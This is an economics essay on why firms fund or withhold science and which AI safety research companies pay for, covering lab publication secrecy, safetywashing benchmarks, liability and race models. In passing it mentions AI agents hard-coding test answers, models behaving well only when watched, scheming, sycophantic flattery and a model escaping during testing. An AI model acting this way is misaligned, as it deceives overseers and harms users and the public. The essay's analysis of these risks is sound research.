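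The economists concluded that firms had withdrawn from research itself, rather than doing as much science as before and keeping it secret. They reasoned that secretive firms would hold back applied papers first, because those are closest to products, but firms published fewer papers in basic journals and no fewer in applied ones. Patents kept citing science at the same rate, so it had not become less useful either.

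Competition and specialisation seem to be part of the reason some firms do less science. Firms facing more imports from China did less science but took out more patents. Firms that narrowed their range of business the most also cut their publications the most, which is consistent with Nelson's remark about "fingers in many pies".

Universities may also have mattered. Arora and colleagues argue in a 2018 paper that American universities made corporate laboratories possible by training scientists for them, but later produced research and start-ups that large companies could buy, which made the laboratories unnecessary. In their model, a large company can rely too much on start-ups because it profits from selling a start-up's invention even when several others are just as good and the public needs only one. They suggest that American companies once did more internal research than was useful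 and now do less.

### A firm's own use and its rivals' use

A company has more reason to do science if it can use the results itself. In *Back to Basics: Why do Firms Invest in Research?*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2017) tested this on 4,736 firms between 1980 and 2006. They counted a firm as using its own science when its patents cited papers by its own researchers. Firms that made more use of their own science also invested more in research, and the research they used was more productive and more valuable to them.

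In their 2020 study, Arora and colleagues found that companies publish less when rivals' patents cite their science. They estimate that one more citation from a firm's own patents goes with 0.33 more papers a year, and one more from a rival's patents goes with 0.21 fewer. A firm therefore needs about two citations from its own patents to offset three from rivals' patents.

That rate applies to a typical pair of companies, whose markets overlap by 0.3 on the economists' scale from 0 to 1. For two companies with the same mix of products, the same formula gives a loss of about 0.73 papers per rival citation, so the firm would need more than two citations of its own to offset each citation by a rival. This extends an estimate from manufacturing firms well beyond the average case, but it gives an idea of how much more a firm loses when its research reaches a direct competitor.

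The data suggest that a company mostly can't choose science that only it can use, because research that is useful inside a company tends to be useful outside it too. Papers that a firm's own patents cited received 1.1 citations from other companies on average, compared with 0.1 for papers that they didn't cite. As a company's science moves closer to its products, the company therefore has more reason to do the research and, if its rivals sell similar products, more reason to keep quiet about it.

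The study found that investors valued a firm's science less when rivals cited it. Rosenberg's idea is that companies do science to impress outsiders, but if that were the main motive, investors should have welcomed these citations as a sign of good work.

### Why AI laboratories published in the 2010s

Companies moved into AI research on a large scale while other industries were leaving science to universities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that 0.6% of papers at leading AI conferences had industry funding in 1998, and 9% did in 2022. These figures understate companies' role because their own employees also write papers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) attributes companies' dominant position to money and cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhD graduates go straight into industry.

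The situation resembled that of the United States between the world wars, when universities could not supply what companies needed. This time universities had strong ideas but too few computers. The companies were also large and had other income. Google could afford to wait for results because its income came from advertising.

It is harder to explain why these firms publish their research than why they do it. The best-known case is the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017 in enough detail for anyone to build one. There was hardly any market for chatbots then, so a rival who used the design would take few sales from Google. Publishing also helped with hiring. If AI researchers felt as Stern's biologists did, a laboratory that imposed secrecy would have had to pay them more, and would still have lost some to laboratories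 that let them publish. Google also had a reason to keep the exchange of papers going, because the field was moving fast and other people's papers were full of useful ideas. It is hard to say how much each motive mattered, since all of them were reasons to publish.

### Tighter rules on publication

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has since made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that describes stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, based on accounts from seven current and former scientists at the laboratory. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which draws on the same report, the laboratory holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues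 that a paper should be published at all. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

These accounts all rest on one newspaper's interviews, so they are a single piece of evidence. Counts of published papers support them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares the output of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six American universities. It finds some evidence of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, and of an especially steep one at Google DeepMind.

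A policy change at Google DeepMind matters more than one elsewhere because the lab had been publishing so much. In the same comparison, it had 969 papers on generative AI and 69,453 citations, more than the top four universities combined. OpenAI had 64 papers and Anthropic 62, after an adjustment for authorship. OpenAI had also already become more secretive. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data, and the company gave competition and safety as its reasons.

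Conference papers show a longer decline. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examines five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell notably, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. The remaining industry papers document their methods better than earlier ones did. One explanation the study offers is that they are essentially academic work, written by people with academic backgrounds who happen to work for companies.

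### Whether the theory predicts the change

Unlike the large American companies that withdrew from research after 1980, the AI companies still spend heavily on it, but they disclose less of it than they used to. We would expect secretive firms to hold back the work closest to their products first. This test ruled out secrecy in the older data but points towards it here, since Google DeepMind's six-month delay applies to generative AI, which Google sells.

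Disclosing a method may now cost an AI company far more in lost sales than it once did. Suppose that keeping a method secret for six months had protected just 2% of Anthropic's $16.286 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 from rivals. The secret would have been worth about $326 million in sales, whereas a laboratory with no products would have had no sales to protect. Secrecy also costs money. If the company employs 1,000 researchers at $500,000 a year each and has to pay them 25% more because they can't publish, it spends an extra $62.5 million over six months. The staffing and pay figures are invented, and not all the protected revenue would be profit. But the cost of secrecy depends on the number of researchers, while the cost of disclosure rises with sales, which have grown enormously.

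Delaying publication also costs a company less than banning it. The company keeps most of its head start, and researchers still get credit for their work, although a rival may publish first. If every leading laboratory imposes similar rules, researchers have fewer open laboratories to move to and probably can't demand as much extra pay.

The timing fits the theory less well, because industry's share of conference papers began to fall before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The race to sell chatbots therefore can't have started the decline. Industry's share may have fallen partly because universities published more, which would lower it even if companies published as much as ever. The rules at Google DeepMind are much better evidence for the theory than the conference figures.

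Some of the reported decisions have little to do with preventing rivals from using Google's science. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the laboratory had held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly, and also work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding the poor results looks like an attempt to protect Google's reputation. It is harder to explain why the laboratory would withhold the work on OpenAI, since publishing a rival's faults ought to help Google, but perhaps it feared that OpenAI would publish Google's faults in return. Findings about weaknesses are often safety research, and other developers can't act on findings they never see.

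When several companies keep their research secret, each could also have less reason to do basic research, especially if it employed basic researchers partly to follow what competitors published. In Cohen and Levinthal's formula, secrecy lowers θ, the share of rivals' research that leaks out, which leaves less outside knowledge for a company's own scientists to absorb. They can still learn from university research and from people who move between laboratories.

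## Which kinds of AI safety research a company gains from

AI "safety" can mean a safe product, the knowledge of how to make AI systems safe, or a world in which AI causes no catastrophe. Companies can sell safe products, but they can't charge everyone who benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. People who call AI safety a public good often conclude that companies will spend too little on it, and that argument is stronger for preventing catastrophes than for making products safe.

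### A safe product, shared knowledge and a safe world

A safe product is mostly a private good, so a company can earn back what it spends on making one. For example, if a hospital pays extra for an AI model that doesn't guess at drug doses, the benefit goes to that hospital and its patients, not to hospitals that don't pay.

The method that stops the model from guessing is knowledge, so the company can prevent other developers from using it only by keeping it secret. In the Oxford report *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues expect such restrictions to be temporary, since researchers in this field have usually shared their papers and code. Google DeepMind's tighter publication rules are a reason to doubt that prediction.

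Avoiding an AI catastrophe is fully a public good, because no company can exclude anyone from the benefit, even people who have never used a chatbot. Blomquist and colleagues think markets may therefore provide too little safety.

Public goods also differ in how many parties have to act. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, applied the economist Scott Barrett's scheme for classifying them this way. Some goods need only one party to act. For example, if one country deflects an asteroid, every country is saved. AI Impacts put the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent AI in this group, and expected that some government would probably try to solve it if there were no race. Preventing a race is much harder because every country has to hold back.

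One company may be able to discover a safety method for everybody, but the world is safe only if every developer uses it. Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If one eliminates its own risk, the combined risk falls only from about 4.9% to 3.9%. If it also shares its method and the other four use it, the risk nearly disappears.

A company that fears a catastrophe has a reason to publish its safety methods that doesn't apply to most other research. But this only encourages it to share methods it already has. The company still pays the full cost of developing them, and it has less reason to share a method that would also improve rivals' products.

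### What the leading companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server for papers on how to develop AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They assigned each paper to the topic that fitted it best, and 69 were about human feedback, interpretability, robustness or safety evaluations.

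Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies work on because companies keep some research to themselves. Delaney and colleagues therefore also asked whether each kind of safety research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its AI more useful. They did not consider the personal values of staff and founders, which may matter a good deal at companies whose founders wanted to reduce the risks of AI.

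The table lists their counts next to a rough classification of who benefits. Some of the categories don't match exactly. For example, the figure for misuse combines their counts of papers on robustness and unlearning, but some robustness work deals with accidents.

| Kind of research | Who gains most | Would a company pay? | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | The company and its customers | Yes | 31 |
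| Protection against misuse | Possible victims, and the company if it avoids a scandal | Often, but it may not publish | 12 |
| Interpretability | Other researchers and developers | Some companies would | 19 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | The public and regulators | Yes, but it may prefer easy tests | 9 |
| Alignment theory | Everyone, if it works | Rarely | 2 |
| Study of harms after release | Users and bystanders | Mostly for internal use | Outside the count |

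### Who gains from each kind of research

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind people preferred. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but it also made models much better at doing what users ask, so companies that sell chatbots don't need donors to persuade them to do this work.

The same topic includes ideas that are much further from use in a product. In one, called debate, two copies of an AI argue against each other and a human judges which is right. This might let people supervise systems that know more than they do. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on the techniques that benefit them soon, so a topic can have many papers while its more speculative ideas are neglected.

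Protection against misuse mainly helps people who aren't customers, such as possible victims of a biological weapon. Companies still pay for it, partly because a scandal would hurt them and partly because business buyers want a model that doesn't leak their secrets. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that Anthropic screens dangerous papers out of its training data, uses separate AI models to check users' requests, and employs staff to look for weaknesses.

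An attacker who reads about a way to prevent misuse may learn how to get around it, so it can be sensible to share such methods only among trusted developers, which makes them a club good. Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies leave much of their robustness research unpublished for this reason, so the low count of publications probably understates how much they do. Even good protection at one company does little for the public if criminals can switch to another company's model.

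Interpretability research is harder to explain by profit, because customers rarely notice progress in understanding what happens inside a model. A company may still gain indirectly, because good papers attract skilled researchers and a better understanding of models may help it build better ones. But Anthropic's competitors have much the same commercial incentives, so its history and the interests of its staff are probably a large part of the reason it wrote most of the interpretability papers in the count.

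Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help somebody design a weapon or copy itself to another computer. Companies need these tests to satisfy regulators and reassure the public. They also have a reason to design the tests themselves, since an easy test is less likely to produce an embarrassing result. Outside testers who depend on companies for work may also favor easy tests. Because more company money wouldn't make the testing independent, Delaney and colleagues think governments and philanthropists should fund evaluations however much companies spend on them.

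Alignment theory most resembles the basic research that Nelson wrote about. Researchers in one branch, agent foundations, try to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely enough to build AI on them. Researchers in another try to prove mathematically that a system's risk is below some limit. Neither branch is likely to improve a product soon, and if either succeeded, every developer could use the result. A British government agency has committed £59 million to the work on proofs.

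*The case for independent AI safety funding* also lists alignment theory among the topics that industry largely neglects. The statement comes from a fund that supports researchers outside companies, so the fund has an interest in this conclusion. The statement names protection against adversarial attacks as neglected too, which fits less well with the ten robustness papers that Delaney and colleagues found.

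Little of the growth in AI safety research has reached alignment theory. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers by companies and others from ten AI conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Over the same period, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, because the rest of safety research grew more than thirtyfold while the number of papers on agent foundations barely changed. The percentages work out at about six such papers in 2020 and eight in 2025.

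Companies have stayed away from agent foundations research, which is good evidence that it is neglected but weak evidence that it is underfunded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long promoted this research but moved away from it because the institute doubted that it would produce significant results in time. Companies may have had the same doubt.

Delaney and colleagues identified two more topics that companies may continue to neglect. One is how AI systems from different developers interact. If two companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so neither company risks much of its reputation. The other is model organisms, which are small models deliberately made to behave badly so that researchers can study them. A company that makes them may alarm the public, encourage regulation and create evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic researchers pioneered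 the method anyway, so commercial incentives don't fully explain which research companies do.

### Harms that appear after release

The 80 papers deal with making AI systems safe during development. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also covers what happens once people use those systems. Its comparison of companies and universities partly reuses the list by Delaney and colleagues. It includes 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025.

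Safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). Most of the companies' safety research was about adjusting and testing models before release. Only 4% of all their papers dealt with high-stakes uses such as medicine and finance or with risks such as misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% at the universities. None of the papers on how AI influences behaviour covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

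The gap between companies and universities depends heavily on the topic. Universities published more than twice as many papers overall. On misinformation, they had 53 papers to the companies' 8, after an adjustment for shared authorship, but on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, they had 28 to the companies' 24. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that follow their commercial interests, because inaccurate answers annoy paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people.

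These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts. For example, only 26% of the medical papers were safety research. The universities' 6% is also low, although they have no product to protect. One likely reason is that they can't see how people use the systems. Companies have records of conversations and failures, but those records may contain evidence of bias or manipulation that a company would rather not publish, especially if it could end up in court.

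A company may still study such harms privately and correct them. This helps its own users, but other developers learn nothing, and outsiders can't check whether the correction worked.

Safety research has grown since then without clearly closing this gap. *Brainrot* (2026) reports over 2,000 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022, and argues that researchers still overlook addiction and the loss of human skills. Silva found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. The difference is partly due to Silva classing research on discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics.

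The totals also depend on how safety research is defined. Safety papers make up about 12% of the 2025 papers counted in *Brainrot* and 6.4% in Silva's count, which covers different conferences. Neither count separates company authors from others, so the growth in safety research doesn't show that companies are paying for more of it.

### Safety scores that rise without safety research

Companies would do some of what they call safety research even if nobody cared about safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024) by asking whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score models, measure anything apart from general ability.

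"Safetywashing" gives each of 26 chat models a capability score based on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is the weighted combination of test results on which the models differed most, calculated with a statistical method called principal component analysis. It accounts for about 70% of the variation in the results. The paper then ranks the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

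| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
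| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so TruthfulQA was more closely tied to general capability than those tests typically were to one another. A company that trains a larger model can expect a better TruthfulQA score without working on truthfulness, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They report that Google DeepMind has used one version of a bias test as a safety measure even though scores on that version have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

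A donor who pays for higher scores on safety tests that correlate with general capability is probably paying for something companies will deliver anyway. Donations are more likely to make a difference where the correlation is low or negative. Sycophancy, for example, got worse as models became more capable, so somebody has to work on it deliberately.

The correlations are weaker evidence about the value of the research itself. Human feedback made models safer in some ways while also making them more useful, and a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything important. Ren and colleagues also show that one measure of how well a model judges its own uncertainty can help compare methods on a single model, but mostly tracks accuracy across different models. All 26 models are far weaker than today's, so some of the correlations may have changed.

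Blomquist and colleagues try to separate safety work from capability work by judgement. They think monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms can be separated from capability work, while reliability and methods for supervising advanced AI are closely tied to it. This is a plausible guide to what companies could share without helping their rivals. But Ren and colleagues found that such judgements are often wrong, so it would be better to measure the connection between safety and capability where possible.

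### How far customers will pay for safety

Some people in the field think most safety research is profitable. In *ceselder's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that alignment is probably the main obstacle to selling AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Customers don't want to buy an agent that leaks personal data, or one that writes a test's expected answers into its code so that the code passes.

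Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case to Kahn, saying that "businesses value trust and reliability". A manager at the software company Salesforce said that customers in finance and health care had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model was more secure. Kahn also reports that businesses chose the model largely because it was better at tasks such as coding, so it is hard to tell how many sales came from safety. But a company that loses customers when its model misbehaves has a reason to fix the model.

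This reason is strongest when customers can see the fault. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10 million requests. A business that makes 100,000 requests a year has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault that year, so it will pay little extra for a model without it. Yet if the model handles a billion requests a day across all users, the fault occurs about 100 times a day. Customers would find a fault even harder to detect in a model that behaved well whenever it expected someone to check. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread doubts that research on scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims, would make a company more profitable, because not all safety research is about getting a model to follow instructions.

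Customers also have less reason to pay for safety when the harm would fall on somebody else. A bank wants an AI model that keeps its account data confidential, but it gains very little if the model also refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. The public has to rely on regulation, the AI company's fear of scandal, or its employees' conscience to prevent such harm.

Consumers may even want things that are bad for them. Amodei argues that companies which earn money from users' attention have an incentive to make their products addictive, while business customers want the work done. He has an obvious interest in this comparison, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. But it fits the evidence on sycophancy, since users may well prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter people. Users complained because the flattery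 was so obvious, but milder flattery might have kept them coming back.

When customers do pay for safety, they pay for a safe product, and the company may earn more by keeping the method secret. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to do more research on honest AI, because customers have more use for a model that doesn't make things up. They also warn that companies might not publish that research, since rivals could use it to improve their own models.

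## How competition and liability change what a company spends on safety

A company can most easily earn back what it spends on safety when the people harmed by accidents would be its customers and they know how risky each product is. For example, if an AI accounting tool's errors cost each user $300 a year, users who know this will pay $300 less for it than for a faultless tool.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research showing that the less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further companies tend to fall short of the right amount of care. A good reputation can partly make up for this, but less so when there are many competitors or their products are much alike. Trout works for a company that insures AI businesses and so has an interest in the subject, but the review draws on decades of work on other industries.

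Competition can raise or lower spending on safety. If customers can tell which products are safer and switch easily, a company may overspend on safety to win them from rivals. But safety research is mostly a one-off cost, and a company with fewer customers earns less from it. Suppose a method costs $60 million to develop and is worth $1 to each of 100 million users. A company with all the users would develop the method, because it would earn $100 million from it. If five companies had 20 million users each, each would earn only $20 million from the method, so none would develop it.

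Customers have little reason to pay for protecting strangers, such as the victims in Trout's example of an AI model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can give companies a reason to protect those strangers. A company that expects to pay $300 million in damages has a reason to spend up to that amount to avoid them, provided that victims can prove who harmed them and the company has the money.

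### One AI provider and several competing customers

Many businesses build products on an AI model they rent, so both the business and the model's provider can make the product safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much each would spend on safety. One example is a group of travel agencies that use the same provider's AI model to answer customers. The AI might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. In the main version of Tsoy's game-theory model, the provider bears none of that damage.

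The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety.
2. Each customer firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much to add to safety itself.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for buyers.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the amount of safety training data from the provider and *k* is the amount from the firm. The cost would be *a* with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the extra cost of accidents, which falls as the data grow, at a speed that depends on β. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data fit a particular firm's work less well. If ρ is one half, 10,000 examples from the provider help a travel agency as much as 100 of its own. But the provider's examples help every firm, while a firm's own examples help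 only that firm.

A safer model is worth more to the firms, so the provider can charge them more for it. But the provider negotiates its fees after it has spent the money on safety, and it has to share the gain with the firms. Suppose a $10 million safety effort would save each of five firms $3 million. If the provider can get half of each firm's saving, it collects $7.5 million and loses $2.5 million, so it doesn't make the effort, although the provider and the firms together would have gained $5 million. The firms would be willing to pay more together, but each negotiates its own fee.

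Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider may supply only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. This happens when ρ is one half and the firms do some safety work themselves, pay a flat subscription, and have the same bargaining power as the provider. The provider supplies even less when it charges by the amount of text processed.

The customer firms tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. For five firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the formulas give an amount of effective safety data about 53% above the level that would maximise combined profit.

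That spending isn't necessarily too high for the public. If buyers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products also count, the best amount in this example is about 58% above the profit-maximising level, so the firms still spend slightly too little. The 58% figure excludes direct harm to consumers from accidents. When many firms sell nearly identical products, spending can exceed even the amount that is best for firms and buyers together. Fiercer competition can also reduce safety overall, because it lowers the profits that firms would risk losing in an accident.

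Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises spending, but that a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using the model. A subsidy for the provider could partly correct its underspending, and the government could recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

These results apply to ordinary errors, such as rude answers and bad advice, which become predictably rarer as developers add training data. Tsoy excludes catastrophes. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the effect of more data, and no customer firm could absorb the cost of a catastrophe. The model also has a single provider, whereas real providers compete.

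### Disasters larger than the company

A court can't collect more than a company owns. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Such a company has too little reason to prevent that harm, even if the law holds it fully responsible.

Suppose a company with assets of $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million. If it could halve the risk for $100 million a year, doing so would spare the public $500 million of expected harm but save the company only $25 million, so a company that cared only about profit wouldn't do it.

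Trout cites strong evidence of this effect from environmental damage, where researchers have also found that compulsory insurance can help. An insurer that can observe how careful a company is will charge a careless one higher annual premiums, long before any disaster.

A company's owners can lose more than its present assets, though. If a disaster destroys the company, they also lose its future profits, which make up most of the value of a fast-growing AI company. Owners of a company worth $1 trillion have a lot to lose from a $1 trillion disaster, even if the company has only $50 billion in the bank. For companies of that size, the judgment-proof problem is most serious when the damage would be many trillions of dollars. It is also worse if the company expects a government rescue, if the victims couldn't prove their case, or if nobody would be left to sue, as after human extinction.

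The wish to survive can also make a company less careful. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail because of an accident or poor profits. A company threatened mainly by accidents may take more care than is efficient, but one threatened mainly by poor profits takes even less care than its limited assets would predict, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Anthropic has huge computing commitments, so a bad year for sales may well seem a more pressing danger to it than a lawsuit.

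### When a rival has the accident

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the accident damaged the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry. Trout expects that an AI accident of this kind would hurt careful AI companies along with the one responsible.

Suppose five companies are each worth $400 billion, and a serious accident at any of them would reduce the value of all five by a quarter. The total loss would be $500 billion, and the company responsible would bear $100 billion of it. If that company lowered its chance of an accident by one percentage point, it would reduce its own expected loss by $1 billion and its rivals' by $4 billion. It would therefore pay up to $1 billion for something worth $5 billion to the industry, before counting any harm to the public.

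A shared reputation gives companies a reason to share safety methods, as fear of a catastrophe does. In this example, if a company shares a method that lowers a rival's chance of an accident by one percentage point, the company itself gains $1 billion. It loses by sharing only if the method also improves the rival's product enough to take more than $1 billion from it. If customers blame only the company that had the accident, its competitors may gain from the accident and have much less reason to help prevent it.

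### The prize for being first

Companies may also neglect safety because they expect an enormous reward for reaching a goal first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the company down.

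When more companies share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. A company with nine rivals will probably lose to one of them if it slows down, while a company with none can take its time and still get the rewards of AGI.

The economists also find that above a critical number of companies, companies race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. With fewer companies, each can expect to benefit from achieving AGI, even allowing for the risk. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect companies "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well try to win.

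Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whichever of two companies builds it, unless it causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe has a 40% chance of happening, and each company would lose 300. The winner's expected payoff is 60 minus 120, or −60. A company that drops out while its rival continues expects −120, because it still bears the risk but can't win. A company that races with an even chance of winning expects −90. Racing is therefore better than dropping out while the other continues, though both companies would prefer that nobody built AGI.

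Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare several policies and find that reducing the number of companies makes the race slower and safer. Limiting computing power or other resources always delays AGI, but its effect on safety depends on how many companies are competing. Limits lower the risk when there are many companies, but can raise it when there are few, because each company then has fewer resources for safety as well as for speed. A government project that puts safety first could also help, partly by leading private companies to be more cautious.

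A company could also promise to slow down. If rivals believed the promise, they would slow down too, and they could all be better off. Such promises have been hard to believe so far. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team leading that work less than a year later. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Laws that bind every company don't depend on trust in the same way, which may be why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions to compete.

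In this model each company chooses only once and can't respond to what its rivals do. The model also simplifies by making companies choose strictly between speed and safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a company can instead take computing power for safety from its customers, which costs it revenue but doesn't slow its research. Gan assumes that a company starts by using 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. In one scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety early on lowers that chance to 14%. These figures depend on assumptions about risk and aren't predictions, but they suggest that a company may be able to do more safety work than a pure race would allow.

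### When two companies hold back

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most capable AI, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government involvement. Unlike the companies in the previous model, these two can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both companies' profits.

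Racing and restraint can both last when

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \le \lambda \le (1-g)\alpha$$

where λ measures how dangerous racing is and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible AI progress. A company's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. If λ is below this range, the companies can't sustain restraint. Above it, restraint can last and all-out racing can't. Within the range, it depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, so it doesn't slow down, although both companies would be better off if they slowed down together.

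When safety improves faster, companies can more easily keep holding back because they give up less growth while they wait. Shared safety research may therefore be worth more than its direct effect on risk suggests, since it also gives companies less reason to race. Secrecy makes holding back harder because, when companies develop models internally long before releasing them, one can build a large lead before the other notices.

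The results are more hopeful than those for the one-off race, but they apply to only two companies. Five or six would presumably find it harder to watch each other and respond. The companies in this model also take safety progress as given, so they never decide whether to pay for it.

### Whether fear of catastrophe is enough

AI developers would lose their businesses in a catastrophe, and perhaps their lives, so it might seem that they need no outside push to prevent one. They do have a reason to prevent it, but only in proportion to the share of the loss that they would bear themselves. A company that cares only about its own losses chooses its safety spending *x* to make this total as small as possible:

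$$x + s \times p(x) \times L$$

Here *L* is everyone's loss from a catastrophe, *p*(*x*) is its probability after the spending, and *s* is the company's share of the loss.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening, and each $1 billion spent on safety halves the remaining chance. The first $1 billion then reduces the total expected loss by $50 billion. A company that would bear 1% of the loss would save only $500 million by spending that $1 billion, so it spends nothing.

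| Share of the loss the company bears | Spending that suits the company | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.1 billion | 0.014% |
| 10% | $2.8 billion | 0.14% |
| 5% | $1.8 billion | 0.29% |
| 1% | Nothing | 1% |

A company that bears a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe has a tenth of the incentive to spend each further dollar on safety. It still spends about half as much as a company that bears the whole loss, because the first few billion dollars reduce the risk so much, but the remaining chance of catastrophe is ten times as high.

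Human extinction is a harder case for this argument because nobody can lose more than their life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values an American life at $10 million, a standard figure in US safety policy. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and has 5,000 employees. By that measure, its owners and employees together would gain about $10.5 billion from cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That is more than Anthropic spent on all R&D in the first half of 2026, so self-interest could justify a great deal of safety research. But the same cut would be worth about $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States, over 3,000 times as much.

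The company would also have to believe that its spending could lower the total risk by that much. If its rivals will build dangerous AI whatever it does, it can't lower the risk by much and may decide to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a catastrophe would hurt every company whichever one caused it. The risk then cancels out when a company compares acting now with waiting, so even a much worse catastrophe wouldn't slow the race. Likewise, in the two-company example above, the expected loss is 120 whether a company races or drops out.

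Fudenberg and Koh find that danger can deter racing because, in their model, a leader that slows down lowers the risk, and its rival may slow down too. This deterrent is therefore strongest for a company that is well ahead or has very few rivals, and weakest for a company in a crowded race.

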